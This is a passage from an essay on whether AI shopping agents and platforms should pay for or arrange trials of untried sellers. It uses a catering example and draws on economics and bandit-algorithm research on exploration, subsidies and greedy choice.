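So a provider with more than 0.25% of the later buyers has a reason to arrange the trial even if it cares about nobody else. The share it needs depends on the newcomer's prospects and on the size of the market. With only 100 later buyers, for example, it would need 2.5%.

Some providers may already be big enough. Suppose agents handled 1% of all bookings, and each provider's share of agent bookings matched its share of the November 2026 orders in Forter's network. Muse, with 53%, would serve about five of the next 1,000 hosts, who would gain about 32 between them. ChatGPT, with 18%, would serve about two, who would gain about 11, so it would do better not to pay for the trial, even though the market as a whole would be nearly 6,000 better off if it did. In a market of many small providers, the argument from scale would therefore fail, and the only remaining reason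 to explore would be a duty to strangers.

Large providers could also free ride on each other when results are public. Suppose two providers each have 40% of the later buyers. Each provider's users gain 2,400 whichever provider runs the trial, and a provider that waits for its rival to run it saves its own users 15. But those users lose an expected 6 on every purchase they make while it waits, so by the third purchase they have lost more than the 15 saved. Free riding between providers of this size therefore shouldn't cause much delay.

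Another argument is that large providers are responsible for the bookings newcomers would have got by chance if everyone didn't rely on one model. Providers would then have to give newcomers roughly as many trials as they lost. But the hosts who made those chance bookings usually got something they wanted, such as a caterer around the corner. An agent that asked its users about such preferences and acted on them would restore some of the lost trials without making anyone worse off.

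These sums assume that later buyers learn how the trial went. If only one host in ten tells the agent about the dinner, the expected gain from a trial falls to 600s and the provider needs 2.5% of the market instead of 0.25%. That gain halves if only half of the provider's users share the first host's tastes. To justify exploration by its benefits, a provider would have to collect the results and make sure that its agents used them. Experiments by Jha and colleagues suggest that agents may not use them well.

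The user who makes the trial is still worse off. If the provider has 40% of the market, its users as a group gain 2,385 after the cost of the trial, but the host who went first gets none of that gain. Unless the provider can make trials worth accepting, as the platform in Slivkins's chapter can, this host takes a loss for other users' benefit.

If the provider spreads trials evenly over its users, across caterers, plumbers, hotels and so on, each user comes out ahead on average, as in the pool of ten hosts. People who use the agent for years can expect to gain a good deal, but not someone who signs up to plan one party and happens to get the new caterer.

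## The case that newcomers and platforms should pay for trials

If the new caterer takes 15 off its bill, a host who books only once can expect to do as well with it as with the incumbent. Even an agent that serves only its user could then try the new caterer, without anyone having to settle what hosts owe to strangers. The caterer might offer the discount to win later bookings, and a platform that earns more when good caterers join might help pay for it. This argument is older than AI agents and comes mostly from economists who study how new firms enter markets.

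### Why a newcomer may have to charge less

Economists disagree about what counts as a barrier to entry. Joe Bain, in *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), said a barrier exists to the extent that established firms can keep prices above the competitive level without drawing in new firms. He gave buyers' preference for brands they know as one cause. George Stigler, in *The Organization of Industry* (1968), defined a barrier as a cost that a new firm must bear but established firms do not.

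The discount of 15 indicates a barrier in Bain's sense, because the incumbent could raise its price by up to 15 before one-off hosts preferred the newcomer. By Stigler's definition, there is no barrier if the incumbent also had to discount its first dinners, because the newcomer is then paying only what every caterer pays when it starts.

*Product differentiation advantages of pioneering brands* (Schmalensee, 1982) gives a reason why the incumbent may never have paid for trials. In the paper's model, a brand either works or doesn't, and buyers find out by using it. Once they know that the first brand works, they will try a later one only if its price is low enough to make up for the risk that it fails, even if it is just as good.

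Suppose the incumbent was the first caterer in town, and hosts who didn't hire it had to cook for themselves, which was worth 45 to them. If its prospects then were the same as the newcomer's are now, hosts expected 55 from it and would have booked it at full price. The newcomer has to offer 15 off because hosts can now get 70 from a caterer they trust. The incumbent never bore that cost, so the discount is a barrier by Stigler's definition too.

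The marketing researchers Carpenter and Nakamoto describe another reason for newcomers' discounts. The first brand may have taken the best position in the market. If one caterer already serves the town's favourite food, for example, later caterers must charge less to make up for a less popular menu. They may have to keep that discount for as long as they stay in business, whereas the discount Schmalensee describes can end once buyers know what they are getting.

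The evidence on how much early brands gain is mixed. *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands*, an analysis from 1986, found that brands which entered a category later had smaller market shares, first in a sample of 82 brands and then in 47 others. But *Pioneer Advantage* traced the history of about 500 brands in 50 categories and found that almost half of the pioneers failed. The firms that led these markets early on entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. So newcomers often overtake the first firm, but we can learn little from this about how many good newcomers gave up before anybody tried them.

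### When the newcomer can earn the discount back

Suppose the newcomer's usual price just covers its costs, so it loses 15 on the discounted dinner. If it proves very good, it can charge later hosts up to 20 more than its usual price before they go back to the incumbent. The chance of that is three in ten, so it can expect to earn 6 on each later booking and recover the discount after three. An office with three orders to come would make the same trial at full price, but the newcomer's three later bookings can come from three different hosts.

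The calculation gets worse if the newcomer can't keep the whole 20:

- If another proven caterer is nearly as good, the newcomer may be able to charge only 5 more. It then expects to earn 1.50 per later booking and needs ten of them.
- If the incumbent cuts its own price by 10, the newcomer must offer 25 off to get a trial and can later charge only 10 extra. It needs nine bookings.
- If hosts want to see five good dinners before they believe the reviews, and each of the five needs the full discount, the newcomer spends 75 and needs thirteen later bookings.

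Sometimes even offering the service for free is not enough to win a trial. A couple planning a golden wedding party may refuse an unknown caterer that offers to work for free, because the food matters far more to them than the bill. The caterer would have to pay them to accept. It would do better to start with office lunches, where a bad meal does little harm, provided that people planning such parties will trust a record built on lunches.

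### How competing sellers can pay for learning

These calculations either treat the incumbent's price as fixed or rely on a guess about its response. In *Learning and Strategic Pricing*, Bergemann and Välimäki (1996) modeled sellers competing on price for a single repeat buyer. Nobody knows at first what each seller's product is worth to the buyer, and everyone sees how each purchase turns out. They proved that every equilibrium in which everyone acts only on current beliefs about the products is efficient. The buyer explores exactly as much as a planner who cared equally about the buyer and the sellers would want. Sellers sometimes charge less than their costs to bring about this exploration.

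The caterers can show why. Let 70, 90 and 40 now stand for what a dinner is worth to an office beyond what it costs to make, so that the price decides how the office and the caterer share that value. After any trial, the worse caterer offers to sell at cost, and the better one charges as much above cost as its advantage allows. Each later order then divides up as follows:

| | Newcomer's profit | Incumbent's profit | Office's benefit |
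|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 0 | 15 | 55 |
| Newcomer proves very good (0.3) | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Newcomer proves mediocre (0.7) | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Average after a trial | 6 | 21 | 49 |

A trial still adds 6 to the total value of each later order, but now the newcomer and the incumbent each gain 6 and the office loses 6. The incumbent gains because it can charge much more if its rival proves mediocre, which is the more likely result. The office loses because the caterers compete hardest while nobody knows which is better.

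Now suppose the office expects n more orders and must choose between a trial today and none at all. The newcomer is willing to go as low as 6n below cost to get the trial. The incumbent won't sell today's dinner for less than 6n above cost, because making the sale would lose it that much in later profit. The office also counts the 6n it will lose on later orders. It tries the newcomer if

55 + 6n − 6n > 70 − 6n, or 6n > 15

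This is the same test as before, so the trial goes ahead if there are at least three more orders. The prices make the office consider what both caterers stand to gain. In a trial, the newcomer sells at 15 below cost, which is the difference between the two dinners' expected values today. Bergemann and Välimäki found the same pricing rule in one of their equilibria and called it "seemingly myopic," because sellers who plan far ahead charge what short-sighted sellers would.

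The result depends on there being only two sellers. In *Dynamic Competition in the Era of Big Data*, Kehoe, Larsen and Pastorino (2017) give an example with three sellers where the equilibrium is inefficient. The third-best seller cares which rival makes today's sale, because a sale by one of them would improve its own chances later, but its price can reflect only how much it wants to make the sale itself. The equilibrium can also be inefficient when one firm sells several products and the buyer learns more from some than from others. The firm might promote the product that reveals the least or the most, depending on which protects its position.

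### When a market explores too much

Bergemann and Välimäki (2000), in *Experimentation in Markets*, used the same kind of model to study many buyers and a new product of unknown quality whose performance everyone can observe. They found that buyers in a single market experiment with the product too much, which counts against the usual case for subsidies.

Suppose only three hosts will ever book a caterer, one after another, and prices work as they did for the office. Trying the newcomer at the first party would reduce that party's value by 15 and add 12 to the value of the next two, so the trial isn't worth making. But the newcomer expects 12 in profit from the later parties, so it will charge as little as 12 below cost. The incumbent also expects to gain 12 from a trial, so it won't serve the first host for less than 12 above cost. The first host has no later orders to consider and can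 get up to 67 from the newcomer but at most 58 from the incumbent. It therefore books the newcomer, which needs to charge only 3 below cost.

The three dinners are then worth 207 in total instead of 210. The first host gets 3 more than the 55 that hosts get without a trial, while the two later hosts lose 12 between them because of higher prices. An earlier working paper, *Market Experimentation and Pricing* by Bergemann and Välimäki (1996), describes the same mechanism, in which sellers want information and buyers are averse to it, but each buyer ignores how a trial affects other buyers. The inefficiency grows with the number of buyers.

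Bolton and Harris found too little exploration in a game with a very similar externality, but their players face fixed payoffs. Here, sellers can pay buyers to explore and then charge for the results. Anyone who argues that markets always explore too little therefore has to explain why sellers can't do this through prices.

In the caterer example, the excess comes from the incumbent's power over prices, and it would disappear if several proven caterers kept one another's prices at cost. Only the newcomer would then profit from a trial, and its expected profit would equal the trial's value of 6 per later order. Bergemann and Välimäki also found that sales approach the efficient path when the new product enters many separate markets. This may be because a catering chain that opens in a hundred towns can use one town's results in all of them, while each local incumbent has only a small stake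 in what hosts learn.

Shopping agents could also help. Suppose one provider's agent chose for all three hosts and gave their interests equal weight. Like the office with repeat orders, it would count the later hosts' losses and turn down the first trial unless the newcomer offered much more.

In other models, buyers sometimes experiment too much. In the two-firm market described in QuantEcon's *Market Diffusion with Two-Sided Learning*, buyers experiment too much when pessimistic about the new product and too little when optimistic. Eeckhout and Weng's *Common value experimentation* (2015) studies products whose quality is linked, such as two brands of the same painkiller. It finds that with more than one buyer, exploration is efficient only if both products are equally informative. Otherwise, buyers try the more informative one too much.

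Sellers who must charge every buyer the same price may pay for too few trials. Weng (2010), in *Dynamic Pricing in the Presence of Social Learning*, studied a single seller whose product suits some buyers and not others. Once a few buyers know that it suits them, the seller is tempted to raise the price, which drives away people who are still unsure, and trials stop too early. But if all buyers value the product alike, the seller subsidises the right number of trials.

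Personal prices could remove that temptation, because the caterer could offer the discount only to hosts who had never hired it. However, using eBay purchases of Apple and Samsung phones and tablets, Kehoe and colleagues estimated that although most buyers would gain from personal pricing, those who were surest which brand they liked would pay more.

The outlook seems worse for goods that people buy once and keep. *Coasian dynamics and endogenous learning* (2026) proves that when buyers learn from one another, a seller of such goods always sells too few, too slowly. Someone choosing a boiler can wait to learn from the neighbours' experience, unlike someone buying for a party on Saturday.

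So a platform shouldn't assume that a market needs a subsidy. If newcomers already discount heavily and expect to charge much more once they have a good record, a subsidy may pay for trials that aren't worth making. A subsidy is easier to justify where prices are fixed, newcomers can't borrow, or most of the benefit goes to later buyers.

### What a subsidy can buy

Peter Frazier, David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg (2014) asked how much exploration a platform can get for a given budget. In their model, each buyer picks the option that looks best, without regard for later buyers, but the platform can offer money to anyone who picks something else. For example, the platform would have to offer a one-off host 15 to try the new caterer.

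In their method, the platform works out at each purchase which option an ideal planner would choose next. With some fixed probability it leaves the buyer alone, and otherwise it offers just enough to make the buyer take that option. Raising the probability saves money but slows learning.

Kempe (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration*, states the exact trade-off. Let b be the budget and ρ the total reward that buyers get, both as shares of what the planner could achieve by choosing for everyone. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the platform gives to each purchase relative to the one before. The platform can guarantee the share ρ in every possible bandit problem if and only if

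√b + √(1 − ρ) ≥ √γ

For a very patient platform, with γ close to 1, this gives roughly:

| Budget, as a share of the planner's total | Reward the platform can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 9% | 51% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 49% | 91% |

The first payments add the most reward, and the last few per cent are very expensive. These guarantees cover the worst case, and ordinary markets can need far smaller payments. In the original caterer example, with fixed prices and 1,000 later hosts, a single payment of 15, about 0.02% of the total value of the dinners, achieves as much as the planner could.

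Setting the payment at 15 also assumes that every host values a dollar equally. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (2015) drops this assumption. A host then accepts the offer only if the money is worth more to them than what they expect to lose, so those who need it most are most likely to accept. Poorer hosts may therefore do more of the exploring, as they might if a provider ran its trials on small orders, but here they know about the trial and are paid for it. That answers the objection about consent, but it won't satisfy people who think the poor shouldn't do most of the product testing.

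### Two experiments with paid trials

Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested whether it helps when an outsider pays for trials of workers. An employer who hires an inexperienced worker learns how good that worker is. If the result is public, the worker benefits through better jobs, while the employer who took the risk gains little. Workers could make up for this by accepting very low pay at first, but if something prevents them, employers will hire too few beginners.

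Pallais invited data-entry workers on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelancers, to apply for ten-hour jobs. Pallais hired 952 at random from the 3,767 applicants who asked for $3 an hour or less, gave some the usual kind of public evaluation and others a more detailed one, and compared their later employment with that of the applicants who weren't hired. At those rates, the wages can't have come to more than about $28,600.

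Getting hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and so did receiving a more detailed evaluation. Because workers were hired at random, the difference can't be due to better workers writing more persuasive applications. Under assumptions Pallais considers plausible, the experiment's benefits to the whole market exceeded its cost. Those assumptions matter because a worker who gets a job thanks to a good evaluation may take it from someone else.

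The result applies well to the new caterer. Some good workers had no work only because nobody had tried them, and a small payment changed that. The effect of the detailed evaluations also suggests that platforms could learn more from each trial by asking more detailed questions afterwards, which costs far less than running another trial. But Pallais paid with research money and didn't need to earn it back. A marketplace that takes a commission on later jobs could recover some of the cost, provided the workers stayed on its site.

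The other experiment took place on one of Google's short-video services. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2024), Yi Su and colleagues at Google begin by noting that when a platform shows unproven videos to a random half of its users, those users tend to be no happier than the rest, and sometimes less happy. Ordinary tests of this kind therefore make exploration look useless or harmful.

Su and colleagues argued that tests that divide only the users miss the benefit of trying new videos, because both groups share it. If users in the first group discover a good new video, the recommender soon shows it to the second group as well, and the comparison shows only the downside of the trials. The researchers therefore divided the videos too, so that each group of users saw only its own share. In one group, the platform reserved some places for new and little-watched videos, and more videos in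 that group went on to find an audience.

This left open whether viewers benefit from a larger choice of good videos. In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues withheld part of the catalogue from some users and found that those users had a worse experience. Together, the results give a platform a selfish reason to explore, since viewers who enjoy a service less will use it less.

The study dates from before shopping agents were common, and trying a video is much less risky than trying a caterer. A viewer can skip a bad video within seconds, but a host who tries a bad caterer may be left with forty hungry guests. The study is more useful here for how it divided both users and videos than for the size of the effects it found. A provider that tested exploration only by comparing users who made trials with users who didn't would make the same mistake, because the other users' agents would soon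 book the good newcomers too.

### Newcomers without cash and bad ones with it

A caterer that has just bought its ovens may not be able to afford many discounted dinners, even if they would pay off on average. Seven in ten newcomers turn out to be mediocre and earn nothing back, so an investor who pays for the discount of 15 needs to collect 50 from each success to break even, before interest. A newcomer that can charge 20 extra on later bookings could repay that after three such bookings, but the investor knows no better than the host which caterers are good.

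A platform is better placed to lend. It sees the results of the trial, handles the later payments and can spread the risk over many newcomers. It could pay for the first discount and take a slightly higher commission from newcomers that succeed. The contract would need to address the risk that successful caterers might then move to a rival platform with lower fees.

The opposite worry is that bad sellers can pay for trials too. Phillip Nelson argued in *Advertising as Information* (1974) that spending on advertising is evidence of quality, because good products win repeat customers and so earn back more of the money. The same should be true of discounts. A caterer that knows it is very good expects to charge 20 extra on every later booking, so one such booking more than covers a discount of 15. A caterer that knows it is mediocre expects no later bookings, so if its usual price only covers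 its costs, it loses the 15.

But a mediocre caterer that normally makes $30 on a dinner still earns $15 after the discount, and it can keep selling to new hosts as long as they don't hear about its earlier dinners. A refund would better separate very good caterers from mediocre ones. Suppose the caterer promises to return $21.43 if the dinner proves mediocre. The host is then as well off on average as with a $15 discount, but only mediocre caterers pay, and they pay every time. However, hosts can complain about good dinners to get the money, so someone has to judge the complaints.

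Discounts and refunds don't harm the host, even when a bad seller offers them, as long as they are large enough to cover the risk. An agent should update that risk as results come in. After one clearly mediocre dinner, the newcomer is worth 40 instead of 55, and the agent should book it again only if the next host gets 30 off.

### Who receives the money

This works only if the host receives the money. If the caterer pays the 15 to the agent's provider instead, the host still expects to lose 15, and the provider has been paid to arrange it. That is effectively a bribe, though the provider could describe it as exploration. Splitting the money doesn't solve the problem, because the host needs the full 15 to break even. A provider that wants a fee should charge it on top of the 15 and tell the host.

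Payment for placement also favours the wrong sellers. Suppose prices are fixed and both caterers make 30 on a dinner at their usual price. They bid for the top place in an agent's results, and the winner gets the booking. If n more bookings will follow, the top place is worth 30 + 9n to the incumbent, because it earns 30 today and avoids a 0.3 chance of losing 30 on each later booking. The place is worth only 15 + 9n to the newcomer, because it has to give the host a discount of 15. The incumbent can therefore outbid the newcomer by 15, and it probably has more cash.

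A platform could avoid this by reserving some places for newcomers, as Google's video service did in the experiment, and filling those places according to the newcomers' prospects and the discounts they offer. Discounts that go straight to the host need less supervision, since the agent can compare them like any other price. But they work only if agents weigh them sensibly, and in experiments, models have differed in how they respond to prices and sponsored labels.

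### Whether platforms want newcomers tried

A platform has less reason to pay for a trial than its users have to want one, because it gets only part of the benefit, through commissions or repeat business from satisfied users. With fixed prices and 1,000 later buyers, a trial is worth 6,000 to those buyers. If the platform captures a tenth of its users' share, it must have at least 2.5% of later buyers as users before it will spend 15 on a trial. A provider that cared about its users' gains as much as they do would need only 0.25%.

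Some platforms may even prefer that newcomers stay untried. A store with its own brand loses sales when a rival product proves good, and a site that depends on advertising from large incumbents may not want to annoy them. Other platforms have strong reasons to help newcomers. A freelance marketplace needs new workers to replace those who leave, and a new delivery service has to build a list of restaurants before any famous ones join.

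Platforms can help at little cost by letting newcomers offer discounts to first-time buyers, showing those offers to every agent that searches, and publishing the results of the trials. If a platform refuses, the newcomer has to look for customers elsewhere, which is hard if most hosts' agents search only on that platform.

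## The case that no deliberate exploration is needed

The new caterer looks worse than the incumbent for a typical host, but many hosts are not typical. Some live next door to the new kitchen, some want a dish that only the newcomer cooks, and some need a Saturday when the incumbent is fully booked. A loyal agent will book the newcomer for these hosts because it suits them better, and everyone else can then read their reviews. If this happens often enough, nobody has to decide which hosts should accept a worse-looking caterer so that others can learn from the result.

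Suppose one host in ten lives near the newcomer and would save 20 on delivery. The newcomer is worth 75 on average to that host (55 + 20), more than the incumbent's 70. On average, nine other hosts will book the incumbent before the first nearby host appears. If the first of those nine had deliberately tried the newcomer, that host would have lost 15, but the next eight would have gained 6 each and the nearby host would have gained 7 from knowing the result. By waiting, these ten hosts lose 40 between them. This loss happens only once, whereas if nobody lived nearby, it would grow by 6 with every purchase.

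The variety in this example comes from differences among the hosts, so it can survive even when they all use the same model, as long as the model takes those differences into account.

### When greedy choice learns enough

Theorists study this argument with *contextual bandits*, in which the decision-maker sees facts about the user or the options before each choice. In the linear version, an option's expected payoff is a weighted sum of those facts, and the decision-maker has to learn the weights. For a party, the facts might include the number of guests, the budget and the distance to the kitchen.

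Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, give each option its own weights. Their greedy algorithm estimates the weights from past results by ordinary regression and always picks the option with the highest predicted payoff. They prove that, with two options and sufficiently varied users, the algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, the slowest rate any algorithm can achieve in this setting.

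They call the variety they need *covariate diversity*. Let X be the list of facts about a user. There must be some λ greater than zero such that, for every list of numbers u,

smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ × 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}] ≥ λ

Here u is the difference between the estimated weights of the two options, so the term in curly brackets selects the users for whom the first option currently looks at least as good. The eigenvalue would be zero if there were no such users or if they never varied in some respect. The condition therefore means that varied users keep choosing each option, however wrong the estimates are. Bastani and colleagues use this to show that the estimates for both options converge to the truth, after which the greedy chooser makes mistakes only when the options are nearly tied.

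This condition is demanding for the catering market. Some fixed share of hosts must still find the newcomer the better bet after a run of terrible early reviews. The condition must also hold for the true weights, so the newcomer must really be the better choice for a fixed share of hosts. With three or more options, Bastani and colleagues prove only that greedy choice succeeds with some probability.

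Greedy choice often does better in practice than its worst cases suggest. A 2018 study by Bietti and colleagues, cited by Bastani and colleagues, compared algorithms on 524 public datasets from medicine, language, sensors and other fields. Greedy choice had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of them. However, *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes the results of large experiments as mixed, with exploration clearly useful in some settings. None of the 524 datasets was a market where new sellers kept arriving without a track record.

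A provider can test which situation it is in. Bastani and colleagues also propose an algorithm called Greedy-First, which starts out greedy and keeps checking whether it is collecting enough varied data on each option. It explores only if that check fails, at which point the decision-maker can either give the neglected option some trials or drop it. Greedy-First has the same long-run guarantees as standard exploring algorithms, without needing varied users, and it explores less on average. Before asking any user to accept a worse option, a provider could run a similar test to find out which newcomers its users already try on their own.

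### Whether a newcomer needs a record first

Slight random variation in the options' features can make deliberate exploration unnecessary, depending on what the results for one option reveal about the others. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) considers an adversary who chooses the features to make learning as hard as possible, after which random noise shifts each feature a little. If the same weights apply to every option, greedy choice needs no initial data, and its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

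If each option has its own weights, greedy choice needs a small number of initial observations of every option, which Kannan and colleagues call a "warm start." They describe simple cases in which, without a warm start, regret has a constant probability of growing in proportion to time, despite the noise.

If the same weights apply to every caterer, reviews of the incumbent also help predict the newcomer's dinners. Once hosts learn from the incumbent that guests love fresh pasta and hate waiting, an agent can work out what a caterer with fresh pasta and fast service is worth before anyone hires it, so the newcomer barely has a cold start. But if part of what makes a dinner good is the cook, and no list of features captures that, the newcomer has its own weights and needs a warm start. Catering and most other experience goods are probably closer to this second case.

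The warm start does not have to grow with the number of later users, though. A fixed number of early trials, perhaps paid for by the caterer's discounts, could be enough for loyal agents to do the remaining exploration without intending to.

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) proves stronger results for shared weights. It averages regret over a known range of possible weights and lets the greedy chooser update its estimates in batches. With slightly noisy features, the chooser's regret grows no faster than about the cube root of the number of rounds, so eight times as many users would at most roughly double it. The greedy chooser also does nearly as well as any other algorithm on the same problem, including those that explore deliberately.

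The proof shows that a greedy chooser ends up with the data an explorer would have collected deliberately. Suppose it has the results of two dinners with different features. Averaging them and adding some random noise gives a realistic result for a dinner with features halfway between the two. With enough varied results, the greedy chooser could use this method to reconstruct the outcome of any trial an exploring algorithm might have made. After t rounds, it therefore has at least as much information as the explorer would have after t/Y rounds, where Y is the length of a batch.

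The cube root depends on noise that affects each option separately, as when one kitchen is closer to this host and another is closer to the next. Such noise makes near ties between options rare. A later paper, *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020), covers noise that shifts every option by the same amount, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. In the worst case, no algorithm can then do better than roughly the square root, but greedy choice still comes close to the best that any algorithm can achieve.

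### How exploration can burden a minority

Variety among users also creates a problem for deliberate exploration, because some users may end up doing most of it. Raghavan and colleagues illustrate this with drivers who must cross a river by one of two bridges. 95% of drivers can reach only the top bridge. Of the remaining 5%, one in twenty can use either bridge, and the rest can reach only the bottom one.

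Suppose a navigation service gives a bonus to less familiar options, and most of its drivers can only take the top bridge. The service soon has plenty of data on that bridge, so it sends the few drivers who have a choice over the bottom bridge to collect data there. If the top bridge is faster, those drivers lose time because the majority also uses the service. If they had been the only users, the top bridge would have been the less familiar one, and the service would have sent them over it.

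Raghavan and colleagues prove that the minority's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds when the service learns from everyone, but stays below a constant when it learns from the minority alone. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's presence instead reduces the minority's regret by the same margin. No algorithm can achieve the lower regret in both cases.

The losses in this example are small. With a million trips, about 2,500 drivers have a choice, and the bridges differ by only 0.001 on a scale where a good trip is worth 0.5. Even if all 2,500 took the wrong bridge, they would lose the value of about five good trips in total. But the pattern could recur in markets where more is at stake. If most parties need a large kitchen that only the incumbent has, an exploring agent would send the newcomer the few hosts who could have used either.

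Raghavan and colleagues prove that when features vary enough, greedy choice serves the minority nearly as well as any algorithm could, whether that algorithm learns from everybody or only from the minority. People who worry about fairness therefore have a reason to rely on accidental exploration wherever it works.

### How greedy crowds fail

Results are much worse when buyers' tastes don't vary. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies a line of buyers who all want the same thing. Each sees every earlier result, chooses once between two options, and either likes the purchase or doesn't. Each option starts with N reviews.

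The textbook failure, in which the better option gets only bad early reviews, becomes exponentially less likely as N, the number of early reviews of each option, grows. Banihashem and colleagues found a much more common failure, in which the better option's early average is slightly too low and the worse option's average never drops below it. No buyer then chooses the better option again. If the two options are close in quality, the probability that the better option's early average is too low is roughly constant, and the probability that the worse option's average never drops below it is at least proportional to 1/√N. Going from 100 early reviews of each option to 400 therefore only halves this lower bound on the chance of failure.

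When both options have long records, each mistake does little harm, because the bound matters mainly when the options are nearly equally good. With 100 reviews each, that means a difference of very roughly ten percentage points in buyer satisfaction rates. A caterer with one or two reviews is at greater risk, because an unlucky start can hide a much larger advantage.

Banihashem and colleagues model pessimistic buyers, who score an option with n reviews by its average rating minus √(η/n), where η measures their pessimism. If the options start with enough reviews, these buyers fail at least about as often as buyers who go by the plain average, however large η is. An agent booking a golden wedding has good reason to be cautious in this way.

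Optimists, who add √(η/n) instead of subtracting it, help even if they are a small share of buyers. The part of regret that keeps growing with time shrinks exponentially as their optimism increases. Making them rarer adds only a fixed amount of regret, which doesn't increase as the market grows. Banihashem and colleagues point out that optimism is a well-documented human bias, so human shoppers may have been exploring by accident. An agent that replaces everyone's hunches with one careful estimate would end this accidental exploration. A provider could add the optimism back, but the exploration would then be deliberate.

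These failures don't contradict the good results for varied users, because the model leaves variety out. Slivkins and colleagues give a general test for whether a greedy chooser can get stuck. They call an imagined version of the world a *decoy* if its best option is worth exactly the same in the real world but is not the best there. A greedy chooser stuck on that option would see nothing to correct its mistake. In the caterer example, suppose the newcomer's dinners are really worth 90. The world in which they are worth 40 is a decoy, because the incumbent's dinners are the best there and are worth 70 in both worlds. If hosts knew that the best caterer's dinners were worth exactly 90, there would be no decoy, since after a few dinners worth 70 they would know to look elsewhere.

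For any problem with a finite set of possible worlds, Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy choice is sure to keep its regret from growing in proportion to time only if there is no decoy. Without a decoy, almost any sensible algorithm also succeeds. In several standard models where all users are alike, almost every version of the problem has a decoy. When users vary, greedy choice may succeed or fail, and success seems to require both diverse users and a formula that uses fixed weights to link features to payoffs. Catering has diverse users, but such a formula probably doesn't capture how food tastes. When there is a decoy, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of getting stuck is above zero, so it may still be very small.

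Greedy choice also does well in some models where a very large number of options are almost as good as the best. In a city with hundreds of good caterers, hosts may lose little if a few excellent ones go unnoticed. Unnoticed caterers who go out of business lose much more, but a loyal agent works for the host.

### Cheap inspection

An agent can learn a lot about a newcomer without hiring it, and Lucier and colleagues examine how much this helps. In their model, a firm must pass a series of yes-or-no *screens*, in a fixed order, to satisfy a customer. The early screens cover fit, which an agent can check before buying, at a cost. Any later screens cover quality, which the host discovers only at the party. Each firm has its own chance of passing each screen, and everyone learns about those chances from earlier customers.

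If one inspection covers all the screens that an agent can check in advance, the best strategy is to give each firm a score, or *index*:

index = V × Q − P − c/π

V is what a satisfactory dinner is worth to the host, and P is the price. Q is the estimated chance that a caterer who passes inspection will deliver a satisfactory dinner. Each inspection costs c and succeeds with estimated probability π, so finding a match costs c/π on average. The agent inspects caterers from the highest index down, hires the first that passes, and ignores any caterer whose index is zero or less.

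Suppose a good dinner is worth 900 to the host, the new caterer charges 700, and Q is 0.9. Before inspection costs, that leaves 110. If an inspection takes 10 dollars' worth of the host's time and half of inspections succeed, the index is 110 − 20 = 90. Now suppose the caterer fails several early inspections through bad luck, and the estimate of π drops to one in twelve. The index falls to 110 − 120 = −10. If no other host values a good dinner more highly, nobody inspects this caterer again. But if an AI agent can do the inspection for 1 dollar, the index is 98 even with the lower estimate, so the caterer is inspected again.

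Customers therefore either learn the truth about a firm or stop trying it for good. As long as a firm's index is positive for the keenest customers, some of them will eventually reach it, because every firm ranked above it fails some customers' screens. The firm then keeps producing evidence, and beliefs about it converge to the truth. Once its index drops to zero or below for everyone, the evidence stops and the bad impression becomes permanent. This can happen to a newcomer before anyone has tried it, if customers expect so little of newcomers in general that its first index is below zero.

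The argument again relies on variety among customers, because some try the newcomer when the incumbent doesn't suit them. No customer in the model picks a firm to benefit later customers.

Cheaper inspection changes which firms customers inspect and when, which could in principle leave later customers worse informed. Lucier and colleagues rule this out by imagining that each firm's results are written in advance on a tape. The tenth inspection of a firm then reveals the same thing whether inspection is cheap or expensive, even if it happens years earlier when inspection is cheap. Cheaper inspection only moves the point at which customers give up further along the tape, so any firm lost when inspection is cheap would also be lost when it is expensive.

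### When more thorough checks lose good firms

More thorough inspection can backfire if later customers see only whether a firm passed or failed. Lucier and colleagues prove this with an example of a single firm that suits 99% of customers. Customers know that it suits either 99% or 1% of them and think both equally likely. One early failure is enough to make them give up on the firm, but failures are so rare that this happens only about 1% of the time.

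Now agents start checking one more thing before buying, and the firm is known to pass this extra check for two customers in three. The firm then fails inspection 34% of the time, usually because of the new check. Customers who see only "failed" can't tell a failure on the new check from a sign that the firm suits almost nobody, and they still give up after a single early failure. The chance of losing a good firm rises from about 1% to at least 34%. The extra check would not cause this harm if customers could see which check the firm had failed. Lucier and colleagues prove that, in that case, more thorough inspection can never shrink the set of learned firms in the long run, provided that a single payment covers all the checks.

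The same problem explains why, in the simulated markets of 15 firms, far fewer firms survived thorough inspection when the platform recorded only pass or fail. Each firm faced five checks and passed each about two-thirds of the time, so only about 13% of full inspections ended in a pass. With only pass or fail recorded, raising the number of checks before purchase from three to five cut the average number of surviving firms from 10.5 to 6.7. When the platform recorded the result of each check, the average barely changed (13.4 to 13.3). Customers still gained from more thorough checks because they avoided bad purchases, but with all five checks, their welfare score was higher when the platform recorded the reasons for failure (0.92 against 0.76).

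The general pattern held when Lucier and colleagues varied the number of firms, their prices, their chances of passing and how much customers' valuations differed. But all the firms in a simulation start with the same reputation, so the results are better evidence about whether a firm can survive bad luck than about whether it can compete with one that already has 400 good reviews.

Thorough checks can also raise prices. In their November 2026 revision, Lucier and colleagues let firms set their own prices and found cases where more selective inspection left customers worse off even though no firm was lost. Each customer had fewer suitable firms to choose from, so those firms could charge more.

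### Sharing the reasons for a rejection

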